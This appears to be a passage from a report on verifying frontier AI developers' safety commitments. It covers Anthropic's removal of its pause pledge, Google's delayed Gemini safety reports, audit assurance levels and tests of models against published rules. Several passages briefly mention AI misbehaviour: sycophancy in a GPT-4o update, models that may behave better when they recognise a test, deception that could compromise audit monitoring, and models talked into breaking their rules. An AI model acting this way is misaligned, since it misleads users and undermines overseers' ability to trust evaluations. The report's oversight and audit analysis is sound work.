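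Zhu had no comparable figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Zhu also does not infer an intent to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may simply be enthusiastic about the parts they added. California and the EU already require some explanation when a developer revises its framework, but Zhu argues that developers should have to list each material change and its direction.

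### What happened to Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most disputed revision in the study is Anthropic's version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the original policy of September 2023, as Zhu reproduces it, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the one narrow exception as covering an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

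The pledge had already softened before 2026. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic wrote that if it could not put the ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu classed this as a weakening and found no mention of it in the company's account. The same version widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then make a case to the US government for regulation. But version 2.2 still contained the promise to pause training.

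Version 3.0 has no general promise to pause. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into two groups. The first contains plans it expects to carry out whatever others do, and the second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix keeps two conditional promises to delay models that could greatly speed up research. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, until its own protections are as good as theirs. Anthropic admits it will often not know whether these conditions hold. Outsiders will usually know even less, so it would be very hard to show that Anthropic had broken either promise.

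Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. It loosened its commitments on future models and safeguards. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model now appears only among the recommendations.

In a long post explaining the revision, Anthropic (2026) said it was separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, and introduced two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models. The company described the new promises as "more realistic unilateral commitments". The post does not contain the word "pause", but Zhu counted the end of the pause pledge as announced because Anthropic said which type of commitment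 it was changing and in which direction. That is a reasonable application of Zhu's rules, though a reader who did not know the old policy could easily have missed the change. That difficulty also helps explain why coders disagreed so often about what counts as an announcement.

Zhu found 86 material changes in this revision and judged that Anthropic had identified 28 of them. Of the 60 changes to existing commitments, 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It moved commitments on security audits into a compliance document without saying where they had gone. It announced the new schedule for Risk Reports, but did not mention that it had dropped an old requirement for a full assessment once a model had used roughly four times as much effective computing power.

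A redline would have shown all of this. Anthropic published one for version 2.2 and for each update after 3.0, but none for 3.0 itself. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to record differences from the previous version in the policy's changelog. The changelog entry for version 3.0 calls it "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post.

### Was the pledge harmful, or was it never binding?

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen. In remarks to TIME that Futurism quoted, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments made little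 sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and stresses that he speaks for himself, thinks the pledge was already causing harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect models against state-backed attackers that quickly without a pause, perhaps of years, or something with much the same effect. Staff therefore had to choose between long shots and ordinary incremental work. The prospect of a pause also caused the pressure he described on people interpreting the tests.

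Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone into action. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and he thinks a company that paused during it would look deluded and encourage its rivals. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he doesn't think anyone can write down in advance when it would be wise.

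Critics replied that a promise to pause only matters when the company would lose a lot by pausing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. The same commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. In a remark quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI developers, claimed that he had been right to call the policy empty. Another reader asked where he had said so beforehand.

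Karnofsky answers that the company could always revise the policy and that the text had long included an exception. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what, or of people making important plans because of it.

The exception excuses less than he suggests. Under the old text, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them only if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection, and it then had to take its case to the government. Williams and Freund observe that under the new text, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic removed the rule instead of using the exception, and by its own account it did so before the situation the rule was meant for had arisen.

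The pledge did constrain Anthropic to some extent, so "never binding" goes too far. Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak than they would otherwise have been, because work across many teams had to meet a public standard. The rewrite also took a year from when he began pushing for it in February 2025. But the pledge could not bind the company once its leaders had decided that pausing would be a mistake, which was the case the critics cared about.

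Williams and Freund were also unhappy about the change at first, but they came to think that openly dropping the pledge was better than keeping one the company would not follow. They worry, though, that other developers will loosen their policies too without adopting the new reports. Their judgement about which policy is better is sensible, but it leaves open whether Anthropic let down people who had relied on the old one. That depends on what staff told those people as well as on the policy's text.

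Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause fits Karnofsky's view that a company can pause without having promised to. It is weaker evidence against Kaplan, who was talking about training, not release. The chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in a personal essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two days later, the company's policy page still listed July's version 3.4 as current. Anyone who wants to judge Anthropic's next release against Amodei's announcement will need a dated copy of the essay.

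## What documents does a finding need, and how much does each prove?

A dated copy of the promise is the first document a checker needs, but it cannot support a consistency finding alone. The smallest file that can do so contains five things:

- the commitment, in the wording that applied when the promised act was due
- proof of the release date and of who could use the system from then on
- the system card, including every earlier version of it
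- evidence that the promised test or safeguard existed, and from what date
- the developer's reply to the specific allegation

The developer's reply belongs in the file, both for fairness and because a developer that answers a precise question may give a date or name it had not published. Google did this in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### The file on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety results. It had promised to report on its models, in the White House pledges of 2023, in a G7 code of conduct later that year and at Seoul in 2024. In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the White House pledges almost certainly covered the model, since Google advertised it as ahead of its rivals. At Seoul, Google had also promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider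 outside evaluations "as appropriate". It had promised as well to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment.

The dates below come from Nolan and Kahn, TIME, the model cards, and *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the model, labelled "experimental" |
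| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a model card is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | Google's head of product for Gemini tells TechCrunch that there is no card because the release is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that Google has not answered whether UK or US government testers examined the model |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a short card with no results on dangerous capabilities |
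| 28 April | 34 | Google adds those results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
| 9 May | 45 | Google revises the card to cover a second snapshot |
| By late June | About 90 | Google publishes a longer technical report, which, according to PauseAI, does not name the testers either |
| 29 August | 157 | Sixty UK parliamentarians accuse Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google denies it |

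Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that PauseAI published the parliamentarians' letter. The signatories, including former defence secretary Des Browne, alleged a "failure to honour" the commitments. They asked Google for a more sensible definition of deployment and a timetable for future safety reports.

Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers. But it said the UK institute had received the model only after the release on 25 March. In the spring, Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate".

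The label "experimental" does not change the release date. Google described experimental rollouts as limited, but within days of the launch it opened this one to all free Gemini users, who number in the hundreds of millions according to TIME.

### What changed in the model card

Google replaced the card at the same web address each time. PauseAI's background paper, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, links to copies that the Internet Archive saved on 17 April and 2 May. Anyone who saw only the current card would miss some changes that matter to the dispute.

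In the first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025), Google wrote that it had held its evaluations "prior to release" and listed tests under its safety framework among them. In the 9 May version, Google removed those words from the sentence and described the framework tests separately, without dating them. This may be only editing, but the Seoul promise is about what Google did before deployment, so those are the words a checker would most want. Even the April wording is ambiguous, because the card covered a "preview" that followed the experimental release, and "release" could mean either.

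Some of the results changed too, although they describe the same snapshot from March. Google reported them as differences from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Automated test of the March snapshot | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of safety policy in text | 3.6 points lower | 7.0 points lower |
| Violations in answers about images | 4.2 points lower | 0.8 points lower |
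| Following instructions while staying safe | 12.6 points higher | 4.3 points higher |

Google explained that it had improved its tests and that the new figures are not comparable with earlier ones. That explanation is reasonable, but someone who quotes "Google's model card" without a date could correctly give either set of numbers.

The May card also suggests how Google might have assessed the model before release without these results. Google sets an alert threshold well below each capability threshold. If a model stays under the alert threshold, Google assumes that models built before the next round of tests will not reach the capability threshold. Its tests of Gemini 2.0 therefore gave it confidence about Gemini 2.5. When Google tested Gemini 2.5, the model reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the capability threshold. Neither card gives the date of that test.

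### What the Gemini file supports

Google eventually published a report, as it had promised the White House. The pledge sets no deadline, but the natural reading is that a report on a release should come with the release, when people are deciding whether to use the model. A signatory that wanted an extra month could have asked for it, and perhaps should have, since a release-day deadline may rush the testers. It is fair to call the report late, but calling the pledge breached relies on an unwritten deadline.

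The finding on Google's promise to assess risks before deployment should be "not shown". Google has said it tested the model before deployment, and nothing in the file contradicts this, but there is no dated record of the dangerous-capability tests. The UK institute's late access doesn't prove a breach, because Google had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". TIME's article does not say when the three other testers got access.

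The critics' strongest case is about the promise to explain how outsiders take part. PauseAI calls Google's conduct an explicit violation, because Google did not say whether governments were involved even when reporters asked. Five months after the release, Google emailed a magazine some names but did not describe what the testers did. That silence is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, although Google could again point out that the promise has no deadline.

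Google has more public documents to check than most developers. The 2025 AI Agent Index covers public documents on 30 prominent AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as browsing or shopping for a user. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, published in February 2026, developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from third-party tests for 23. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

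The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, about 15%, but the gaps were concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other systems. For agents that work through a web browser, 64% of the safety entries were empty. Leon Staufer, who led the update, said that many developers document the underlying language model but say little about the agent built on it. The index counts only what developers had published by the end of 2025, so an empty entry, like a zero in the White House scores, does not prove a breach.

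### Ranking the evidence

A blog post is enough to prove when a model came out, and a report is enough to prove that its developer published one. Promises about what a company does internally before release are harder to verify. The evidence for those, roughly from weakest to strongest, is as follows.

| Evidence | What it can prove | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's statement | What the developer said, and when | Phrases such as "rigorous safety checks" fit almost any testing |
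| The developer's published data | Which tests it reports running, and with what results | The developer picks the tests and the comparison, and may change both |
| An outside evaluator's report | What someone else found with the access they had | A clean result may reflect a short test or restricted access |
| Records shown in confidence to a reviewer | That dated logs, approvals or results exist | The developer may choose which records to show, and the public has to trust the reviewer |
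| Sworn or regulatory filings | What the developer will state at legal risk | A carefully drafted answer can be true and still avoid the question |
| Staff disclosures | What people did in practice, including things nobody wrote down | One employee sees only part of the company and may have a grievance |
| Direct inspection | That a safeguard worked on the system and day inspected | The company may run other systems, or change this one the next day |

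Staff disclosures are the hardest evidence to rank because their reliability varies widely. An engineer's account backed by a dated email is stronger evidence than most regulatory filings, but an anonymous rumour is weaker than a blog post. Employees may also keep quiet. In early 2026, Anthropic revised its internal reporting rules to add channels and a way to ask informally whether something might violate its policy.

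Statements also deserve more weight when they hurt the company making them. Google gained nothing by saying that the UK institute got the model late, so there is little reason to doubt it. Anthropic similarly reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Such admissions are good evidence of the faults they describe, but they don't show that the company found or disclosed every fault.

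An outside evaluator's report can be less independent than it looks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators usually get private access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can substantially influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

### Why public documents cannot settle the security of model files

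Even if a developer published everything it safely could, readers still couldn't tell whether it had kept some of its promises. The clearest example is a promise to protect model files. A careful company and a careless one can publish the same paragraph about security, because neither can safely publish the details that would distinguish them.

Anthropic's 2024 outline of its planned security measures is fairly specific. It includes requiring more than one person to approve access to model files, searching its premises for surveillance devices, and using decoys such as fake model files to catch intruders. Anthropic described the plans as non-binding and left out sensitive details. A reader cannot tell whether the decoys exist, and revealing their locations to prove it would make them useless.

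Testing the public product also would not show whether the stored model is secure, because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company can defend its public service well while leaving the storage behind it exposed. A thief could then run the stolen model without any of the product's safeguards. They add that at least two leading AI companies have already had research-related intellectual property stolen.

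A compliance review could settle much of this. Someone other than the responsible team checks whether the developer followed its own framework, using records the public cannot see. Suppose Larch has promised that no employee can copy its model files without a colleague's approval. A reviewer could draw 40 access requests at random from Larch's logs and check that a colleague approved each one. The reviewer could also watch an engineer request access, then try to access the files without approval. If Larch passed every check, the reviewer could publish that result without describing the approval system.

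The result would not rule out skipped approvals. If 5% of all requests had skipped the approval, a random sample of 40 would include none of them about 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). If 2% had skipped it, the sample would include none about 45% of the time. The logs might also omit a copy that someone made by another route.

### Who reviews, what they see and what they publish

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how to organise these reviews and distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework is good enough.

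Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), AI evaluation firms, consultancies, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The accounting firms have the most experience with compliance reviews and can handle confidential material, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm. This suggestion is in tension with their advice to avoid reviewers who sell the same company other services, including model evaluations. For instance, Google named Apollo Research as one of the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Apollo would be a questionable choice to review whether Google had tested that model properly.

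The reviewer could see four kinds of information, and the later ones are generally more sensitive:

- organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements by managers, which show how the company means to govern itself
- internal reports, written procedures and approval emails, which show whether a process exists
- staff interviews, meetings and walkthroughs, which show how people carry it out
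- system logs, test results and the reviewer's own tests, which show whether the safeguard works

After a review, the company could publish nothing, announce only that the review took place, or release a summary or a detailed report with redactions. Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three packages. In the most limited, an accounting firm reads the high-level documents and the company announces the review. That announcement would add almost nothing to an evidence file, since a company that failed the review could make it too. In the middle package, the reviewers also see internal procedures and interview staff every year, and the company publishes the overall result. The fullest package uses all four kinds of information and ends in a public summary. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either of the first two packages in a first review.

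By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, another AI company, had promised to commission reviews of this kind. Under its current policy, Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewer. However, Williams and Freund explain that version 3.0 of the policy made an independent review compulsory only for a "highly capable" model, a very high bar, and only when Anthropic itself judges that it has "significantly redacted" the report.

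### How much assurance an audit gives

A reader who learns that an auditor found no problems still needs to know how thoroughly the auditor could investigate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear. The paper came out with the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief (Fortune, 2026). Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not aim to be the auditor itself, although it plans some pilot audits.

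| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of one system from the outside, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the system's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
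| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are loose estimates. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become practical by mid-year, with investment, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

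For a consistency finding, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word for what happened internally. A level 2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, checks that the audited model is the one customers use, and reads release checklists and decision records. In one of the paper's sample conclusions for this level, the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". A similar dated statement about Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have settled whether Google assessed the risks before releasing it.

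### Cost, secrecy and auditors who depend on their clients

Besides the auditor's fee, a review takes time from managers, engineers and lawyers. A million dollars is little for the largest developers. Small companies have a stronger objection, because some of the costs stay the same however narrow the review is. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies fix obvious problems through an internal review first, then start with a modest external one.

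Secrecy is a more serious concern, since a reviewer who learns how a company guards its models is a possible source of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents that came through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020, but they reply that banks and cloud providers already let private reviewers inspect their security. Companies can keep documents in a supervised room, limit what each reviewer sees and record every file they open. Reviewers also don't always need the most valuable secrets. For example, they would need the access logs to check Larch's approvals, but not the model files.

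Harder requests, such as examining a model's internals, may need new tools. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used software that lets each side protect its secrets during an evaluation. The trial has so far covered only small systems that customers do not use.

The hardest objection to answer is that auditors depend on their clients. The company normally chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again. Homewood and colleagues reply that auditors also have reputations to protect. But a poorly done audit damages a reputation only if someone finds out, and confidential evidence makes that less likely. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections, including public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled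 on the one that oversees auditors of public companies in the United States. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

These questions became more urgent in late 2026, when AI companies agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The parties to the accord include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai had already asked who would audit the auditors. She has an interest in the answer because her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but Brundage and colleagues had raised the same problem in January. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

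Outsiders should be able to check whether each company hired an auditor by the deadline. To judge a promise about model files, they would also need to know whether the auditor was allowed to see the access logs.

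## Is the released system the one that was tested, and does it behave as described?

Even if every number in a safety report is correct, the report might describe a system that no customer uses. A product such as ChatGPT or Gemini includes a snapshot (one fixed version of a model), the developer's standing instructions to it, filters that block some requests and replies, tools such as web search, and a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. The developer can change any of these after testing and keep the same product name.

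*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own rules for its behaviour. OpenAI blamed the way it had weighted feedback signals. Anyone who tested GPT-4o in March was using a different snapshot from the one users got after the update.

One model name can also cover two versions at once. Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists a second API endpoint for the model. Google optimised the version at that endpoint for agents that use a customer's own tools, and warns that its quality may fluctuate in other uses.

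Some tests deliberately leave out parts of the product. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model would break OpenAI's content rules in typical conversations. OpenAI tested the model without ChatGPT's other safety layers, so it expects fewer violations in the product. The card's comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the launch results, so they are less useful for checking what OpenAI had claimed about those models.

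### What ties a test to a release

Suppose Larch tests a model in early March with no tools and a medium reasoning setting. On 20 March it releases a product under the same name, with web browsing and a higher setting. To show that the tests still apply, Larch would need to publish:

- the exact name of the snapshot it tested and of the one it released
- the dates of the tests and the release
- the instructions, filters, tools and reasoning setting in each case
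- a statement of what it changed in between, and why it thinks the results still hold

The statement of changes matters most, because a product will nearly always differ from the tested system in some way. Requiring Larch to repeat every test after a minor change, such as correcting a typo in the product's instructions, would discourage it from making such corrections. A reworded greeting probably doesn't affect a test of hacking ability, but adding web browsing might.

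Larch could also identify the model file by publishing its hash. An auditor with access to Larch's servers could check the hash, but customers couldn't, because they use the model over the internet and never receive the file.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before it answers (9to5Google, *Gemini 3 Deep Think gets ‘major upgrade’ aimed at practical applications*, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) had described Deep Think as "an optional setting", which suggests that it runs the same model with more reasoning.

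Google's launch post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, reports that the upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar patterns. Comparing this with Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% exaggerates the effect of the upgrade, because that score is without Deep Think. Google reported 45.1% for the earlier Deep Think in November 2025, and the rise from that to 84.6% is still very large. Google AI Ultra subscribers got the new mode at once, and selected researchers and companies got access through their own software. The post contains many benchmark scores but no safety results.

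Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) committed the company to assessing the risks of a new frontier model when it first deployed the model externally. The company also had to do a further assessment of later versions with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but it could skip steps where an earlier assessment was still appropriate. Google DeepMind replaced this version of the framework on 17 April 2026.

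Gallagher reports that the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think was running on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations, and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the later reply as a correction. He says Google maintained that its framework did not technically require the extra tests but promised to share them soon.

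A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. In its announcement, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google called the model the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, so the new model alone could account for 46 points of the 53.5-point gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think.

These documents show that customers had the upgraded mode for a week before Google published any safety results for it. Google's announcement strongly implies that the mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It is less certain that the snapshot behind Deep Think on 12 February was identical to the one Google released and documented a week later, because Google did not name the earlier snapshot.

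If the inference is right, the spokesperson's first reply was wrong or at least badly misleading. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) does describe the new model as "based on" Gemini 3 Pro, and the spokesperson may have had that in mind. But the question was whether old tests covered a new system, and the reply left out the fact needed to answer it.

In the same card, Google reported a full evaluation under its framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". The model stayed below every threshold that would require further safeguards. In cybersecurity it improved on Gemini 3 Pro, and both models reached the lower alert threshold. On a set of AI research tasks, its score relative to humans rose from 1.04 to 1.27, still below the alert threshold. Google dated the results only "as of February, 2026".

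The evidence therefore does not show whether Google kept its promise to reassess the upgraded model before customers got it. The rule on later versions does not clearly set a deadline, and the framework describes assessments both before and after deployment. However, Google uses the assessment to decide whether a model is acceptable to deploy, which makes little sense if the assessment comes afterwards. As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a date for each test would have largely settled the question. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's review of the April revision, finds the new text clearer about when Google reassesses new versions.

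Before people knew about Gemini 3.1 Pro, Noam Brown of OpenAI defended Google on different grounds, in remarks Mowshowitz quotes. Brown argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computing power it uses to answer, and that anyone willing to pay could already build a system around an existing model that outperformed Deep Think. He concluded that developers should test each model with a lot of computing power from the start. Mowshowitz replied that turning such a system into an ordinary product makes its abilities much easier to misuse.

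Both points are somewhat persuasive, but neither removes the need to test the actual setting. After accounting for computing costs, Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro performed considerably worse on its cybersecurity tests with Deep Think than without it, a result few people would have predicted from the ARC-AGI-2 scores.

Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer example of two systems under one name, although the claim at issue was about capability, not safety. In April 2025 Meta advertised a score that put Llama 4 Maverick near the top of LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on unlabelled replies from two models. Meta noted that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model it had released for download. LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the entry to suit voters' preferences. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked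 far lower.

### Testing behaviour against published rules

A checker who has the right snapshot can test whether it behaves as its developer described. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are useful for this because much of their content is specific enough to test. The checker splits the document into individual rules, writes prompts that might lead a model to break each one, and collects several replies to each prompt. A grader, usually another language model, compares the replies with the rule. People then grade a sample of those replies to measure the grader's errors. The checker repeats the prompts on later snapshots.

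In SpecEval, Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers. They took 46 statements from OpenAI's rules, 49 from Anthropic's and 23 from Google's. They used GPT-4.1 to invent a range of situations for each statement and turn them into prompts, and checked a small random sample by hand. They kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all. In one prompt, which tested OpenAI's rule that a model should be "rationally optimistic", a student who had failed an exam asked for encouragement. GPT-4.1 broke the rule by giving unrealistic guarantees.

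The researchers argue that, at minimum, a developer's model should follow the developer's rules as judged by the developer's own model. They deliberately chose this low standard as their main measure. Anthropic's model met it in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The results changed little when the researchers averaged the judgments of three graders from different companies.

These figures do not measure how often the models break their rules in ordinary use. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that they expected to produce a range of behaviour, from good to bad, and a different mix would have produced different averages. Google's figure deserves the least weight as evidence about a promise, because the rules used for Gemini came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, and were not a commitment about Gemini.

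### Why the same model gets such different scores

Several groups repeated the exercise in 2026. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own version, which uses 596 short conversations to test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The difference between the last two could easily be chance.

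*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026), an outside audit, split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An automated tester then tried to talk each model into breaking the rules over long conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2 at medium reasoning effort. At low effort, GPT-5.2 broke the rules in 7.1% of cases, so a result for one setting can't be assumed to hold for the whole product.

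The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from training on the rules, from better training in general, or from models recognising that they were in a test. If much of it came from recognising the test, the released system could behave worse with real customers than it did in testing, even with the same snapshot and settings.

Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, wrote four prompts for each rule, starting with a direct request and ending with adversarial pressure. GPT-4o violated the Model Spec's firmest rules in 58 of 160 replies (36%). They also report that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. Both figures are correct, but the second would tend to rise with more prompts per rule, even if the model stayed the same.

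Rhodes and Singer also compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.5 on half of the prompts, so their figures in the table differ slightly from the 36% above.

| Test of OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec | Prompts | GPT-4o broke the rules in | Later model broke the rules in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | Everyday situations | 28% | 13% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Long adversarial conversations | 11.7% | 3.6% (GPT-5.2, medium effort) |
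| Rhodes and Singer | Direct and adversarial prompts, firmest rules only | 41.5% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |

Oddly, GPT-4o did worse on OpenAI's everyday prompts than in the outside audit's long adversarial conversations. The pass mark probably explains some of this. OpenAI's grader scores each reply from 1 to 7 and counts anything below 6 as non-compliant, so a mediocre reply fails. The outside audit counted only violations that a second check confirmed. A statement such as "GPT-4o follows the Model Spec 72% of the time" therefore means little unless the reader knows the prompts and the pass mark. The more useful result is that the later model did better within each test.

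Rhodes and Singer scored GPT-4o against the Model Spec of December 2025, which came out sixteen months after the snapshot they tested. OpenAI could hardly have trained that snapshot to follow rules it had not yet written. GPT-5.5, released four months after the document, is a fairer test of whether OpenAI keeps its commitments.

Comparing developers is even harder, because some developers' rules are easier to follow than others'. Every model that Rhodes and Singer tested scored higher on Anthropic's constitution than on OpenAI's Model Spec, including models from Google and Meta that had no connection with either document. After adjusting for this difference, Rhodes and Singer found no clear evidence that models followed their own developer's rules better than a competitor's. SpecEval's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI may also partly reflect how easy each company's document is to follow.

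### How grader errors distort the result

A grader can apply a rule too literally. Under OpenAI's rule on imminent harm, the model should offer a disclaimer and generic safety advice instead of detailed instructions. In SpecEval, several models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, and the graders marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues think the models followed the spirit of the rule and that the rule was badly worded. A checker who reported only the score would have counted potentially life-saving advice as a safety failure.

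Rules can also conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve models on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. Where the models disagreed most, they violated the rules 5 to 13 times as often. The paper attributes part of the problem to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules, so some of the violations may reflect flaws in the rules more than in the models.

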